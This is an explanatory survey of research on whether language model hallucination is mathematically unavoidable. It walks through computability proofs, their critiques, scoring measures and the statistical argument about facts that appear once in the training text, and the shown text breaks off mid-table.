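# Is language model hallucination mathematically inevitable, or a product of training incentives?

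## What hallucination is and what "inevitable" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by choosing each word according to probabilities it learned from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their output is nearly always fluent but sometimes false. When a model states a plausible falsehood as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

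In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers disagree about whether developers can eliminate such hallucinations or whether they are mathematically unavoidable, partly because they use the word "inevitable" for quite different claims.

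### How developers build a model

Language models are trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits the model to text. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole document, so a pretrained model amounts to a probability distribution over texts. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI for general readers, points out that the training text isn't labeled true or false. A model at this stage is called a base model, which continues text and hasn't been trained as an assistant.

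Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. They can also encourage abstention, which means replying "I don't know" or asking for more context instead of asserting an answer.

Much of the theory also relies on calibration, an idea most familiar from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other figure she uses. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out this strict form in 1982. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*, need only a much weaker form, which compares the model's probabilities with the training text at a single cut-off.

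A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches, on average, how often it is right. In a city where it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who says "60%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* about a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. They say it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. So a well-calibrated model may still be unable to withhold only its false answers.

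### What counts as a hallucination

The definition excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and lucky guesses, which are not false. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right birthday, it would not have hallucinated, even though it had no more information. A wrong answer that comes with "I'm not sure, but possibly" is an error but not a hallucination, because the reader can see that it may be wrong.

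Hallucinations that contradict the prompt are usually called intrinsic. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a news item reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of analysts' expectations, and a model's summary says the company beat them. A reader can catch this error by checking the input. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict facts about the world. If a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (Jon Fosse did), a reader can't find the mistake by checking the question. The argument over inevitability is mostly about extrinsic hallucinations.

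Faulty reasoning is a different failure, in which the model has the information it needs but draws the wrong conclusion. It can overlap with hallucination. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Those answers are plausible falsehoods, and they also contradict the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one, but careful working cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training text. Fiction written on request is easier to classify. A story about an invented king contains many false sentences but asserts none of them, and the preprint exempts it.

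Definitions differ because the word has moved between fields. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. In summarisation it covered any passage that the source did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, it came to include false statements about the world. Liu and colleagues show how these definitions can classify the same answer differently. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies factual question answering might mark it as correct.

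Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Some critics reject the word altogether, on the grounds that a person who hallucinates misperceives something, whereas a model is indifferent to truth (reviewed in Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*).

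Theorists avoid these problems by studying an abstract set of errors. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a valid set and an error set, and prove results that hold however the texts are divided. They compare this to the theory of image classification, which applies to photographs of dogs and cats without specifying how to label a photograph that contains both. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, go further. Because formally defining meaning in the real world is still an open problem, they posit a ground-truth function that gives the one correct output for every input, and count any mismatch with it as hallucination.

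The abstraction makes proofs possible, but the definition that Xu and colleagues use ignores whether an output is plausible or confident. A garbled reply or a wrong sum counts as a hallucination and, if the definition is read literally, so does an "I don't know" where the function specifies an answer. Yet Xu and colleagues also grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which uses the word in its ordinary sense rather than the formal one.

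### Four ways to score the same answers

Suppose two models each face 100 questions and know the answers to the same 50. One guesses on the remaining 50 and gets 5 right. The other abstains on all 50.

| Measure | How to compute it | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 0 ÷ 100 = 0% |
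| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct | 45 ÷ 45 = 100% | 0 ÷ 50 = 0% |
| Net score | % correct minus % wrong | 55 − 45 = 10 | 50 − 0 = 50 |

The hallucination rate here follows Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who built a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions and publish the net score as its "Omniscience Index". (They also have a category for partly correct answers, which count as not correct. The invented example has none.)

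The guessing model does better on only one of the four measures, accuracy. Real models show a similar pattern. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. Those figures give net scores of −51 and −4, and hallucination rates of about 99% and 33%.

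Learning more facts lowers a model's error rate, but its hallucination rate depends on what it does when it has no correct answer to give. Suppose the guessing model learns 40 more answers, so that it knows 90, and guesses the last 10, getting one right. Its error rate falls from 45% to 9%, but its hallucination rate stays at 100% because it still never abstains.

A low hallucination rate can also make a model that knows little look better than it is. In the results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. That rate is a share of the 84% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, more than it answered correctly. The net score can mislead too, because a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, enough for fourth place among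 the 36 models tested.

### Three claims that share one word

"Hallucination is inevitable" may mean that every model fails on some input. Xu and colleagues prove a claim of this type by constructing, for any computable model, a ground-truth function that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. Their theorem does not establish how often these errors occur.

"Inevitable" may instead mean that a model fitted well to text has an error rate above zero. Kalai and colleagues derive this claim for base models, assuming the models are calibrated. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

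A newspaper reader will probably take "hallucination is inevitable" to mean something stronger, that nobody can get the error rate of deployed systems below a level that matters, even with post-training and search tools. That level depends on the use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The claim also has to specify that the system remains useful, because a system that always abstains has an error rate of zero.

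A model can fail on some inputs and still have an error rate of zero, or close to it. Suppose prompts of *n* characters make up 1/2ⁿ of all the prompts people send. A model that fails on every prompt longer than 40 characters then fails on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs account for less than one prompt in a trillion. If nobody ever sends the prompts a model fails on, its error rate in use is exactly zero. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. In a setting compatible with the impossibility proof, a suitable training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, provided the training data are good and plentiful enough and the developer knows something in advance about how long inputs tend to be. The impossibility proof does not settle whether anyone could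 collect that much data.

A positive error rate in base models also doesn't mean that deployed systems must hallucinate often, or at all. The rate could be as low as one in a billion, and nobody has to deploy a base model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It never hallucinates, because it answers only the questions it has stored and well-formed arithmetic problems, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This example refutes the claim that all systems must hallucinate, but the system is close to useless as a general assistant, so it doesn't show that a broadly useful one could avoid hallucinating.

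How much usefulness a model must give up to reach a low error rate is partly an empirical question. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and whose discrimination, or ability to separate its correct answers from its errors, was in line with published measurements. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With discrimination at the upper end of the range they found in the literature, it still lost about 28%. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly, which would support a practical floor on the error rate. But the simulation only estimates the loss at present levels of discrimination, and better discrimination would reduce it.

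### Who holds which view

Xu and colleagues hold that hallucination is an innate limitation. They reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so developers cannot eliminate hallucination from real models either. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also argues for inevitability, but from the premise that models operate in an open world. Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem about infinitely many inputs but deny that it explains any practical failures, which they attribute to data and algorithms.

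Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech take the other side in the 2025 preprint, which has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They argue that hallucination survives post-training because most tests give no credit for abstaining, so developers end up selecting models that guess. They do not expect perfect accuracy, since some questions have no answer that anyone could determine, but they argue that a model can abstain on those.

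The same four people therefore argue that base models have an error rate above zero but that errors in finished systems are avoidable, and readers have confused the two claims. Two weeks after the preprint, *Computerworld* ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". Illinois Tech's library cites both the article and the preprint in a guide that tells students "we now know" hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI had listed that claim as a misconception in its own post.

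A model's reliability is how consistently it is right or signals that it may be wrong, and its peak capability is the hardest work it can do at least some of the time. If mathematics sets a substantial minimum rate of confident error for useful systems, reliability will trail peak capability however developers train and test their models. If the cause is mainly how developers score their models, the gap should narrow once the most important tests stop rewarding guesses.

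## The argument from computability

Computability theory is the study of which problems a computer program can solve given unlimited time and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Xu and colleagues use the same theory to prove that no training procedure could yield a hallucination-free model for every way the world might be. The proof is short, and nearly all the disagreement is about what it implies for the models people use.

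### The premises

The proof treats a trained model as a total computable function, a program that takes any string of text and returns another string after a finite number of steps. The proof requires nothing else of the model, so the result holds for every architecture and every way of training or prompting. This premise is hard to fault. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but developers can switch this off, and a later version of the proof allows for randomness. Real models have limited time and memory, which makes them weaker than the models in the proof.

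The ground-truth function, *f*, gives one correct output for each input and is also computable. The model can train for any finite time on an endless, error-free supply of input-output pairs, such as "Is shark a fish or mammal?" and "Fish." It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input. Real developers work under much worse conditions, so Xu and colleagues conclude that if hallucination can't be eliminated in this setting, it can't be eliminated in practice either.

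The argument depends little on the assumption that each input has only one correct output. Most real questions have more than one good answer, and Suzuki and colleagues still prove that every model fails when each input is allowed a set of acceptable outputs.

### The diagonal proof

The proof starts by listing models and inputs. A set of models is computably enumerable if a program can print their code one after another so that every model in the set eventually appears, even if the set is infinite. Existing language models run in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list all such models by pairing every possible piece of code with every polynomial time limit, and having the model return a blank if its time runs out. A program can also list all possible inputs, for example in order of length. Xu and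 colleagues give each stage of each model's training its own place in the list, so further training never takes a model out of it.

Suppose the answers are whole numbers, and the first three models (h0, h1 and h2) answer the first three questions (s0, s1 and s2) as follows.

| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | **4** | 3 | 4 |
| h1 | 4 | **2** | 5 |
| h2 | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| Truth in Theorem 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
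| Truth in Theorem 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

To prove their Theorem 1, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question as something different from the bold answer on the diagonal, for example by adding one to it. Since h0 answers 4 to s0, the correct answer is 5, and since h1 answers 2 to s1, the correct answer is 3. The rule continues down the endless list, so every model on it is wrong about at least one question. The correct answers are computable, because a program can find the answer to any question by running the matching model on it and adding one.

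A model might be wrong only once under this rule. In the table, for example, h0 gets s1 and s2 right. Theorem 2 therefore requires the correct answer to each question to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far. The correct answer to s2 becomes 6, one more than the largest of 4, 5 and 3. The model in position *k* is then wrong about question *k* and the infinitely many questions after it, so h0 is wrong about every question and h1 about every question from s1 onwards.

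Neither theorem covers all computable models at once, because no program can list every model that always stops. If one could, the diagonal truth would itself be a computable model with its own row in the table, and it would have to differ from itself where that row meets the diagonal. Theorem 3 instead takes one model at a time. A program can list the successive stages of a single model's training, so for any computable model there is a computable truth that it gets wrong, at every stage, on infinitely many inputs.

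However, the truth in Theorem 3 depends on the model. Another model may learn that truth easily, and because it is computable, at least one program reproduces it without error. Theorem 3 therefore rules out a universal learner, which could learn every truth from examples, but not a model that is right about everything in the world where people will use it.

Xu and colleagues also work out a more concrete case, adapting a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold. A model is given the order of every pair among the first 2*n* items in a ranking and must answer whether one new item comes before another. Xu and colleagues then define the ranking so that the model's answer is wrong, whichever answer it gives. They present such orderings as an abstraction of film rankings and chronologies. But the examples fit either order of the new items, so a person with the same information would also have to guess.

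### A truth built to defeat the model

In these proofs, the correct answer to a question doesn't depend on what the question means. The correct answer to s2 is 6 because three programs answered 4, 5 and 3. If s2 were "How many legs does a spider have?", the correct answer would still be 6, and a model that answered 8 would count as hallucinating.

The closest thing to a real diagonal question is one that refers to the model itself. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, published in the AAAI 2026 proceedings, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest asking a model to write a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of writing. Any sentence it writes will be wrong, and they count a refusal as a failure too because it leaves the task undone. But a person couldn't say a sentence that they cannot say either, and the sensible reply from a person or a model is to point out that the request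 is impossible.

Xu and colleagues do think their result applies to everyday use. In a joint email quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they wrote that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Theorem 3 guarantees only that for each model there is some conceivable set of correct answers that the model cannot learn. The real world has just one such set, and the proof gives no reason to think it is one that a particular model must fail to learn.

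In the same 2024 article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says that the proof appears accurate but is too broad to explain why specific errors happen. He adds that the problem is more widespread than the proof shows, because models also hallucinate in reply to simple requests. A program can compute the answers to simple requests, so a limit on computability can't explain why models get them wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this when they list their paper's limitations.

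*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* connects its claim to the real world differently, by comparing models with people, whose expectations from past cases can later turn out to be false. This may well be a better argument, but it concerns generalising from limited experience and would apply even to a model with no computational limits.

The formal definition can count even "I don't know" as a hallucination, so the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues describe would hallucinate on nearly every question it has no stored answer for.

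Xu and colleagues say in a side note that a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one that was absent from its training data, the diagonal method can make that answer wrong in some formal world. This is true, but it proves very little. Suppose a model has never seen the sum 4,871 + 2,306 and answers 7,177. The answer is correct, even though some function other than addition agrees with all of the model's training data and gives a different number here.

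Their experiments use a more lenient standard than their definition. In one, they gave several models examples of an ordering in a disguised notation, then asked about pairs in which at least one string had not appeared in the examples. They counted a model as successful if it answered "unknown" every time, even though all of those answers would be hallucinations under the formal definition.

### Questions no program can settle

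The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. The answer is a fact about the program, not something contrived to make the problem hard, and programmers do ask models whether a loop will ever end. Shi and colleagues show that a model must fail to identify the right answer for infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, someone could put the right answers for those programs in a table, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

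This argument avoids the objection about artificial truths, but it still depends on the model having to give a definite answer. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) treats the limit on systems that must answer yes or no as a standard consequence of Turing's work, and asks what limit remains when a system may also abstain. Imamura counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations. A system could avoid them all by abstaining on every question, so the limit has to be on coverage, the range of questions that a system answers.

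The example is mathematical proof from a consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Some statements follow from the axioms, some contradict them, and some are left undecided. No program that always stops can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, however it treats the undecided ones. A system that never answers wrongly must therefore abstain on some questions that do have a proof or a disproof. In simpler theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Imamura says explicitly that none of this is an estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate.

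Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, draw a much larger conclusion from Gödel and Turing. They argue that every stage of a model's work, from the collection of its training data to the checking of its output, carries some probability of hallucination that no improvement can remove. They make five assertions:

- No training set contains every true fact.
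- Models cannot retrieve facts with complete accuracy.
- They cannot classify what a user intends with complete accuracy.
- No training can stop them from generating falsehoods.
- No fact-checking can catch every falsehood.

To show that training data is always incomplete, they imagine a model stating that some true facts are missing from its own training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they argue, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count unverifiable output as hallucination. This makes a true statement a hallucination, which contradicts the usual definition. Gödel's theorem is hardly needed to show that training data is incomplete, since any finite collection of text omits some facts. An omitted fact leads to a hallucination only if the model asserts something in its place.

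In their argument about retrieval, they represent a model as a program that accepts only the correct answer to a prompt, then show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is of that kind. Their proof mistakenly treats "accepts only this string" as "accepts this string", but a standard construction repairs it. The larger problem is that the result concerns predicting the behaviour of all possible programs and does not show that any particular program makes mistakes. Similarly, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program adds correctly, but particular programs, such as those in pocket calculators, do add correctly.

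A similar gap appears in the argument about generation. Banerjee and colleagues reason that a model can't predict when its output will end, so it can't predict what it will generate, and therefore it can generate anything, including falsehoods. The first step relies on a proof that models of the usual design can simulate any computer program. As deployed, though, a model always halts, because it stops when it produces a special token or reaches a fixed maximum length, as Xu and colleagues note. The last step doesn't follow either, because a program whose output nobody can predict may still be unable to produce certain outputs. For example, a program that runs a long calculation and then prints either "yes" or "no" will never print "maybe", even if nobody can predict which answer it will give.

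In the argument about fact-checking, an output counts as a hallucination if it differs by even one character from an ideal model's reply, so a true answer in different words would count as one. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which itself argues that hallucination is inevitable, observes that an earlier argument based on the work of Gödel and Turing has more to do with detecting hallucinations when access to the truth is limited than with how models generate text.

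In a closing demonstration, Banerjee and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write a five-word sentence, to insert before it a notice that five more words were left, and to keep adding earlier notices for as long as mathematically possible. A complete response would have no beginning, and none of the models produced one. But a question with no direct answer can still have a correct reply. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that those axioms don't settle it.

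### Limits of time and memory

Many problems that a program can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. Xu and colleagues list several on which any model running in polynomial time must fail. Writing out every string of *n* characters over a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, because there are 2ⁿ strings. Deciding statements of Presburger arithmetic takes even longer in the worst case, and even a model allowed exponential time would fail on some of them. Other entries are conditional, such as the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of integers add up to a target. Polynomial-time models must fail on it only if P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

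These results imply that a polynomial-time model must eventually fail as problems grow, but they do not establish at what size. Xu and colleagues tested the string-listing task on five models from the Llama and GPT families, the newest dating from 2024. They counted a model as successful if it produced a complete list in any of three runs. With the letters *a* and *b*, Llama 2 managed strings of up to two characters, Llama 3 up to three and GPT-3.5 up to five. Two versions of GPT-4 managed up to six, and all five models failed at seven.

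Xu and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their theory, but the complete list for seven characters has only 128 entries and takes up 896 characters, far fewer than any of the models could output. They themselves call the failure surprising. A short script would produce the list, though the instructions forbade the models to reply with one. Exponential growth cannot explain a failure on such a small case, so something else about how those models worked must have caused it.

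The difficulty of a problem guarantees a wrong answer only if a model has to give one. FlowingData, a website about data and statistics, reproduces part of *Computerworld*'s account of the OpenAI preprint. The account lists computational intractability among three factors that made hallucinations inevitable, on the grounds that even superintelligent systems could not solve cryptographically hard problems. But a system that cannot break a cipher can say so instead of guessing.

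Shi and colleagues add a limit on memory. They measure a model's capacity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. They then take a ground truth that barely fits within that capacity and change it at one input, so that the correct output there is a random string too long for the model to store. Random strings have no pattern to exploit, so the model gives the correct output almost no probability. Their everyday example is asking for the third paragraph on page 78 of *1984*, word for word. Giving the model a copy of the book would remove the limit in that case. They think this limit may be the most common of their three in practice (the others are diagonalisation and uncomputability), and it is closer to what people ask than the diagonal argument is.

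### Retrieval as an escape route

Many chatbots can search a collection of documents and pass what they find to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Xu and colleagues say their Theorem 3 does not apply to such systems, because these systems receive information about the truth from a source other than training examples. They think external knowledge could be effective but say nobody knows how well it would scale to real tasks.

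Shi and colleagues go further and claim an "absolute" escape. They model the document collection as an oracle, computability theory's term for an imaginary device that answers questions correctly in one step, including questions that no program could answer. They define the truth as the oracle's answers, so a model that copies those answers is always right. They use a diagonal argument to show that a model without the oracle fails on some question.

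The second half of that theorem is true by definition, because the oracle and the truth are the same thing. Real document collections contain mistakes and omissions, and search can return the wrong page. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, retrieval fell short of the oracle. They invented a set of scientific facts, such as that an element called Aurorium is a room-temperature superconductor, and had the model Mistral-7B answer 1,000 questions about them. With retrieval, it was right about 98.6% of the time, but it scored 76.5% on a measure of robustness with noise in 15% of the data. A hybrid that also trained the model on frequently requested facts was slightly less accurate, at about 96.5%, but much more robust, at 92.3%.

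The diagonal method also applies to systems that use retrieval. A model combined with a fixed collection of documents is still a single computable function, so one can construct a truth that it gets wrong. The exemption that Xu and colleagues allow makes sense only if the documents carry information about whichever truth the system faces. Even an oracle would leave some questions open, because, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, machines with an oracle cannot solve their own halting problem.

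### Worst case against probability

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still make errors very rarely, like the model that failed only on prompts longer than 40 characters. Theorem 2 therefore does not by itself establish hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional", as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes it to do. How often the errors in Theorem 2 occur depends on how often people ask each question. Suzuki and colleagues give an example with weights that halve at each step. Suppose s0 makes up half of all the questions people ask, s1 a quarter, s2 an eighth, and so on. Under the truth in Theorem 2, the model in position *k* is certain to be wrong about question *k* and every later question, which together have a probability of (1/2)ᵏ. This probability is 1 for h0, so h0 is always wrong. It is one half for h1 and about one in a million for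 h20, although h20 is also wrong about infinitely many questions.

In Theorem 3, the list consists of successive stages of one model's training. With each additional stage, the errors that the proof guarantees start further along the list of questions, and under these weights their total probability halves.

The guarantee can be weak even on the one question constructed to make a model err. Shi and colleagues' version covers models that choose their outputs at random, and it treats every output as a correct answer to that question except the model's most probable one. The model's chance of error is then at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. If the outputs are strings of ten lower-case letters, the guaranteed chance of error is only about one in 141 trillion.

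Suzuki and colleagues begin their reply by strengthening the impossibility result. They construct a single truth on which every computable model hallucinates infinitely often, whereas Theorem 3 needed a different truth for each model. They place all computable models in one infinite sequence, which exists even though no program could print it. They then define the correct output for the *i*th input as the first string that none of the first *i* models returns for that input. This truth differs from every computable function, so it is uncomputable and therefore even further from ordinary questions than the truths of Xu and colleagues.

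Their positive theorem, that a suitable training method can make hallucination as improbable as a developer likes, holds for any truth, including that one, but it places conditions on the data. The training inputs must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' later questions. Every training answer must be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say it would be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were. There must also be enough data. An unlucky sample might still miss some common questions, so the theorem guarantees success only with high probability, which more data can bring as close to certainty as the developer wants.

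How much data is enough depends on how long the inputs are. If the developer knows in advance the minimum share of inputs that will be no longer than each given length, the theorem gives a sufficient amount. Otherwise, a sufficient amount still exists, but nobody can say beforehand what it is.

The proof uses a program that memorises its training data. The program stores each training question with its answer, repeats the answer if that question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. To keep the probability of hallucination under 1%, the developer first finds a length that fewer than 0.5% of inputs exceed. The developer then gathers enough examples that the shorter questions still missing from the store also make up less than 0.5% of inputs. Even if every blank reply is a hallucination, the total stays below 1%.

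The amount of data required is enormous. Suppose inputs use only 26 letters and a space, and just under 0.5% of them are longer than 20 characters, about the length of "What is language?" Suzuki and colleagues' formula then requires roughly 10³⁴ examples for a 99% chance of keeping the probability of hallucination below 1%. Present models train on trillions of tokens (more than 10¹²). Suzuki and colleagues warn against treating such figures as a forecast, because they deliberately assume nothing about language that might make learning easier. They did this to match the generality of the impossibility proofs, which allow any set of correct answers.

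This is why Suzuki and colleagues attribute practical failures to data and algorithms, including how much computation an algorithm needs, rather than to the limits that diagonal arguments establish. They compare the remaining errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept a method that fails on a huge number of possible messages as long as those messages almost never occur. They acknowledge that whether this is good enough depends on the use. A low average error rate on ordinary questions also gives little assurance if someone is deliberately searching for inputs that fail.

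The positive theorem leaves a lot about real training unproved. Base models learn from text that contains falsehoods, and much of it looks nothing like the questions users will ask. Developers also don't train these models by filling a dictionary, and Suzuki and colleagues prove nothing about whether developers' actual methods would approach the same guarantee with a feasible amount of data.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem about training data. For any training method and any fixed number of examples, there is some truth and some distribution of questions for which the trained model will, on average, hallucinate at least half the time. This limit is statistical, so it would apply even to a learner that could solve the halting problem. They conclude that a method that ignores the regularities of language will, in the worst case, do little better than rote memorisation.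 A model that learns the rules of addition can answer sums it has never seen, but no such rule would let it work out one person's birthday from other people's.

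## The statistical argument about base models

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact "arbitrary" if a model can learn it only from text that states it, such as a person's birthday. They proved that a calibrated base model must make false claims about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Unlike the diagonal proofs, this result quantifies how often a model errs on ordinary statements.

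Kalai and Vempala's main example is a sentence that reports who ate what, when, where and why. If someone types that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna, a phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich". But a model that makes up the whole sentence in the same way, including a restaurant and a day, will almost always describe a lunch that never happened. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow a rule.

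### Facts that appear once

The proof relies on the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses a sample to estimate the chance that the next item from the same source will be one not already in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Ana's birthday, three give Ben's, and Cara, Dev and Eli have one each. Three of the ten statements appear only once, so the singleton rate is 30%, and the next statement has roughly a 30% chance of being about somebody new. The reasoning is to treat each statement in turn as the new one and compare it with the other nine. Ana's and Ben's birthdays would still appear among the other nine, but Cara's, Dev's and Eli's would not, so three of the ten statements would have been new.

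The 30% is a share of statements, not people. Three of the five people, or 60%, appear only once. The phrase "20% of birthday facts", used in informal summaries, could refer to either share, but in the theorems the denominator is always the number of training examples.

A calibrated model gives the birthdays of unseen people about the same total probability as they have in the source, which here is about 30%. The ten statements contain no information about when these people were born, so the model has to spread that 30% over all possible dates. Only one date in 365 is right for each person, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false statements.

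Kalai and Vempala state the result for a training set of *n* documents. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The hallucination rate here, called the error rate in the rest of this section, is the share of the model's output that is false. Miscalibration is measured by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then comparing each group's share of the model's output with its share of the source. The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the last term allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

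They also show that this minimum cannot be raised much. In their example, a program repeats facts from its training data 70% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 30%. Given enough data, the program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than the singleton rate. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that calibration alone does not force a higher error rate.

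### From writing to judging

The 2023 theorem covers only text that a model generates without a prompt, and it leaves out answers such as "I don't know". In the *Nature* paper, published online in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to prompted text and to such answers. They do this by comparing generating valid text with the apparently easier task of recognising it.

The second task, "Is it valid?", is to label each example as valid or as an error. Half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from the set E of all plausible errors. A classifier's misclassification rate is the share of examples it labels wrongly. Labeling by coin toss would give a rate of 50% on average.

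Any language model can serve as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This is also the chance of picking any particular error at random from E. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts. It measures calibration only in a weak sense, at a single cut-off.

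### The proof above and below the cut-off

The proof deals separately with texts on each side of the cut-off, and assumes that the training distribution contains no errors.

The classifier labels everything above the cut-off valid, so the only examples it misclassifies there are errors. Errors make up half of the classification examples and are equally likely, so each misclassified error adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. The model generates that same error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. The model's error rate above the cut-off is therefore at least twice the classifier's misclassification rate there.

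Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns too low a probability. Valid texts make up the other half of the examples, so doubling the misclassification rate here gives the share of the training distribution below the cut-off. The share of the model's output below the cut-off is at most δ smaller. At most |V| valid texts fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the cut-off consists of errors. Adding the bounds for the two sides of the cut-off gives the theorem.

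Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the training distribution always gives the right date. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum error rate from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
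| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
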